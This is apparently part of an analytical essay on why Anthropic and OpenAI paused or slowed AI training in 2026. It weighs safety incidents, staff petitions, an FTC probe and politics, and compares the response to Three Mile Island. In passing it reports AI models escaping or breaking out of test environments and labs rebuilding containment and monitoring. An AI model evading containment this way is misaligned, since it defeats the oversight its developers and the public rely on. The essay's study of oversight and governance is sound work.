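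Amodei wrote that Anthropic had recently decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security before training its next generation of models. Anthropic therefore moved pretraining from November to January. Amodei wrote that the delay was "not due to any safety or security incidents" (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

Anthropic's denial is fairly good evidence that no hidden incident triggered the delay. A company that delays a model to protect its weights has an obvious reason to deny that somebody has just stolen them, but Anthropic had listed its shares less than two weeks earlier, and shareholders could have sued over a false denial.

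This is weaker evidence that the summer's events had no influence. Anthropic wanted the time partly to improve alignment, the layer where it had said in its September assessment that its models fell short. It also said there that it supported slower development partly because alignment is hard to test reliably. Anthropic could have raised its standards because of these cases even if none of them triggered the delay.

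Amodei himself put more weight on the speed of AI progress. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he said two things had convinced him that AI companies must slow down. The first was how much faster AI had been advancing since about the summer. The models' growing ability would explain why Anthropic wanted more time even if every test environment had worked properly. Without the break-ins, the company would probably still have called for a slower pace, as it had in June, but it might not have delayed its own training as soon.

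Outsiders could not easily check how much Anthropic gave up. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company might have just finished a round of pretraining and planned to spend the next weeks refining the results, in which case it would have lost little. Another pointed out that Anthropic was also moving researchers from capabilities to safety, which a gap in the schedule would make harder to explain. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) called the essay a step in the right direction but argued that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. His group, the AI Futures Project, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

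Anthropic may have been sincere despite the small estimate, since a company could be badly frightened and still believe that a longer delay would only let its rivals overtake it. But fear explains the decision to delay better than it explains the length of the delay.

OpenAI's proposal on the same day is harder to connect to any event. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman suggested that labs agree on limits to AI's abilities, and that anyone wanting to exceed a limit first show that their safeguards were adequate. They suggested measuring ability by how well a model predicts text. Neither of OpenAI's escapes gives a reason to choose that measure, since a model with any given score can be well or badly contained. In a policy statement, OpenAI cites its chief scientist's call for "extreme caution" about AI that improves itself. That worry about what models may soon be able to do fits the proposal better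 than the escapes do.

### Other pressures in the same months

Employees were calling for a slower pace before the first pause. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported on 30 July that more than 1,200 people at leading AI companies had signed a petition asking Washington to support an international system for slowing development. The day before, Altman said he had discussed the "need" to slow down. OpenAI's first pause began eight days after the Axios report, so staff pressure may have contributed to it. Resignations that autumn may also have contributed to later steps. But the signatories wanted governments to act, and many had presumably read about the Hugging Face break-in, which may have influenced them.

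The US Federal Trade Commission had begun an investigation over the summer. In mid-October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, and CBS News reported that the commission wanted documents on safety incidents and safeguards. Later that month the commission demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. The subpoenas became public too late to explain either of OpenAI's pauses on their own, though OpenAI's lawyers may have heard from the commission earlier. They are a more plausible influence on the November announcements. Anthropic had warned that the investigation could bring significant costs and force it to change how it designed its models.

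However, because the commission can act on broken promises, a company under investigation has a reason to avoid making new ones. It can still benefit from showing investigators safeguards that already work. The subpoenas therefore explain OpenAI's long description of its safeguards on 18 November better than they explain Anthropic's new promise of a 14-day wait.

Anthropic may have acted partly to win support in Washington. Amodei presented the company's voluntary steps as a "demonstration of our belief" in the principles he wanted Congress to adopt. Lotz noted that the balance of power in Washington was about to shift and that calls for restrictions on AI were growing. Anthropic therefore had an openly political reason to act that November and to publicise what it had done. However, it could have made its case to legislators more easily by publishing the principles alone.

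The call for a general slowdown also attracted suspicion because it came from Anthropic. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that the company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. A leader might gain from rules that keep everyone in their current position, but it gains much less from delaying only itself, so this objection applies better to Amodei's September essay than to the delay. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, was less sure of any single motive. He thought that Anthropic sometimes did the right thing to its own disadvantage, sometimes did not, and sometimes had no choice, though outsiders could not easily see that.

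Some of these pressures came from the break-ins. The commission asked about safety incidents because some had occurred. If an investigation then pushed a company into a promise, the models' behaviour was an indirect cause of that promise.

### The example of Three Mile Island

Something similar had happened in the American nuclear industry. Companies had been running commercial reactors for about two decades without an industry body to set standards, inspect plants and share reports of mishaps. On 28 March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. By December the electricity companies had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to do all three.

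The Three Mile Island accident followed a missed warning. In September 1977 a valve stuck open at a similar reactor in Ohio, and the operators misread what was happening in much the same way as the Three Mile Island operators later did. The Ohio operators recovered in time, but the lesson did not reach those at Three Mile Island. Anthropic's break-in of January 2026 went unnoticed and had similarly little effect until somebody looked for it.

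The accident's influence is also hard to separate from that of the threat of regulation that followed. President Carter appointed a commission of inquiry within weeks, and the federal regulator stopped issuing new operating licences for a time. The companies set up the institute before the commission reported in October, since its report called the institute "recently created", but they could already guess that regulation was coming. Like chemical companies, they also stood to suffer from one another's accidents.

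AI companies have a similar reason to worry about one another's mistakes, but in 2026 they mostly responded separately. OpenAI rebuilt its containment, and Anthropic rebuilt its monitoring. METR's investigation of Anthropic's four incidents was the closest equivalent to a nuclear inspection. Anthropic gave METR wide access to records and allowed employees to share confidential information. But the agreement ran for eight weeks and METR could extend it only if Anthropic agreed, whereas the nuclear institute's inspectors returned to every plant every couple of years.
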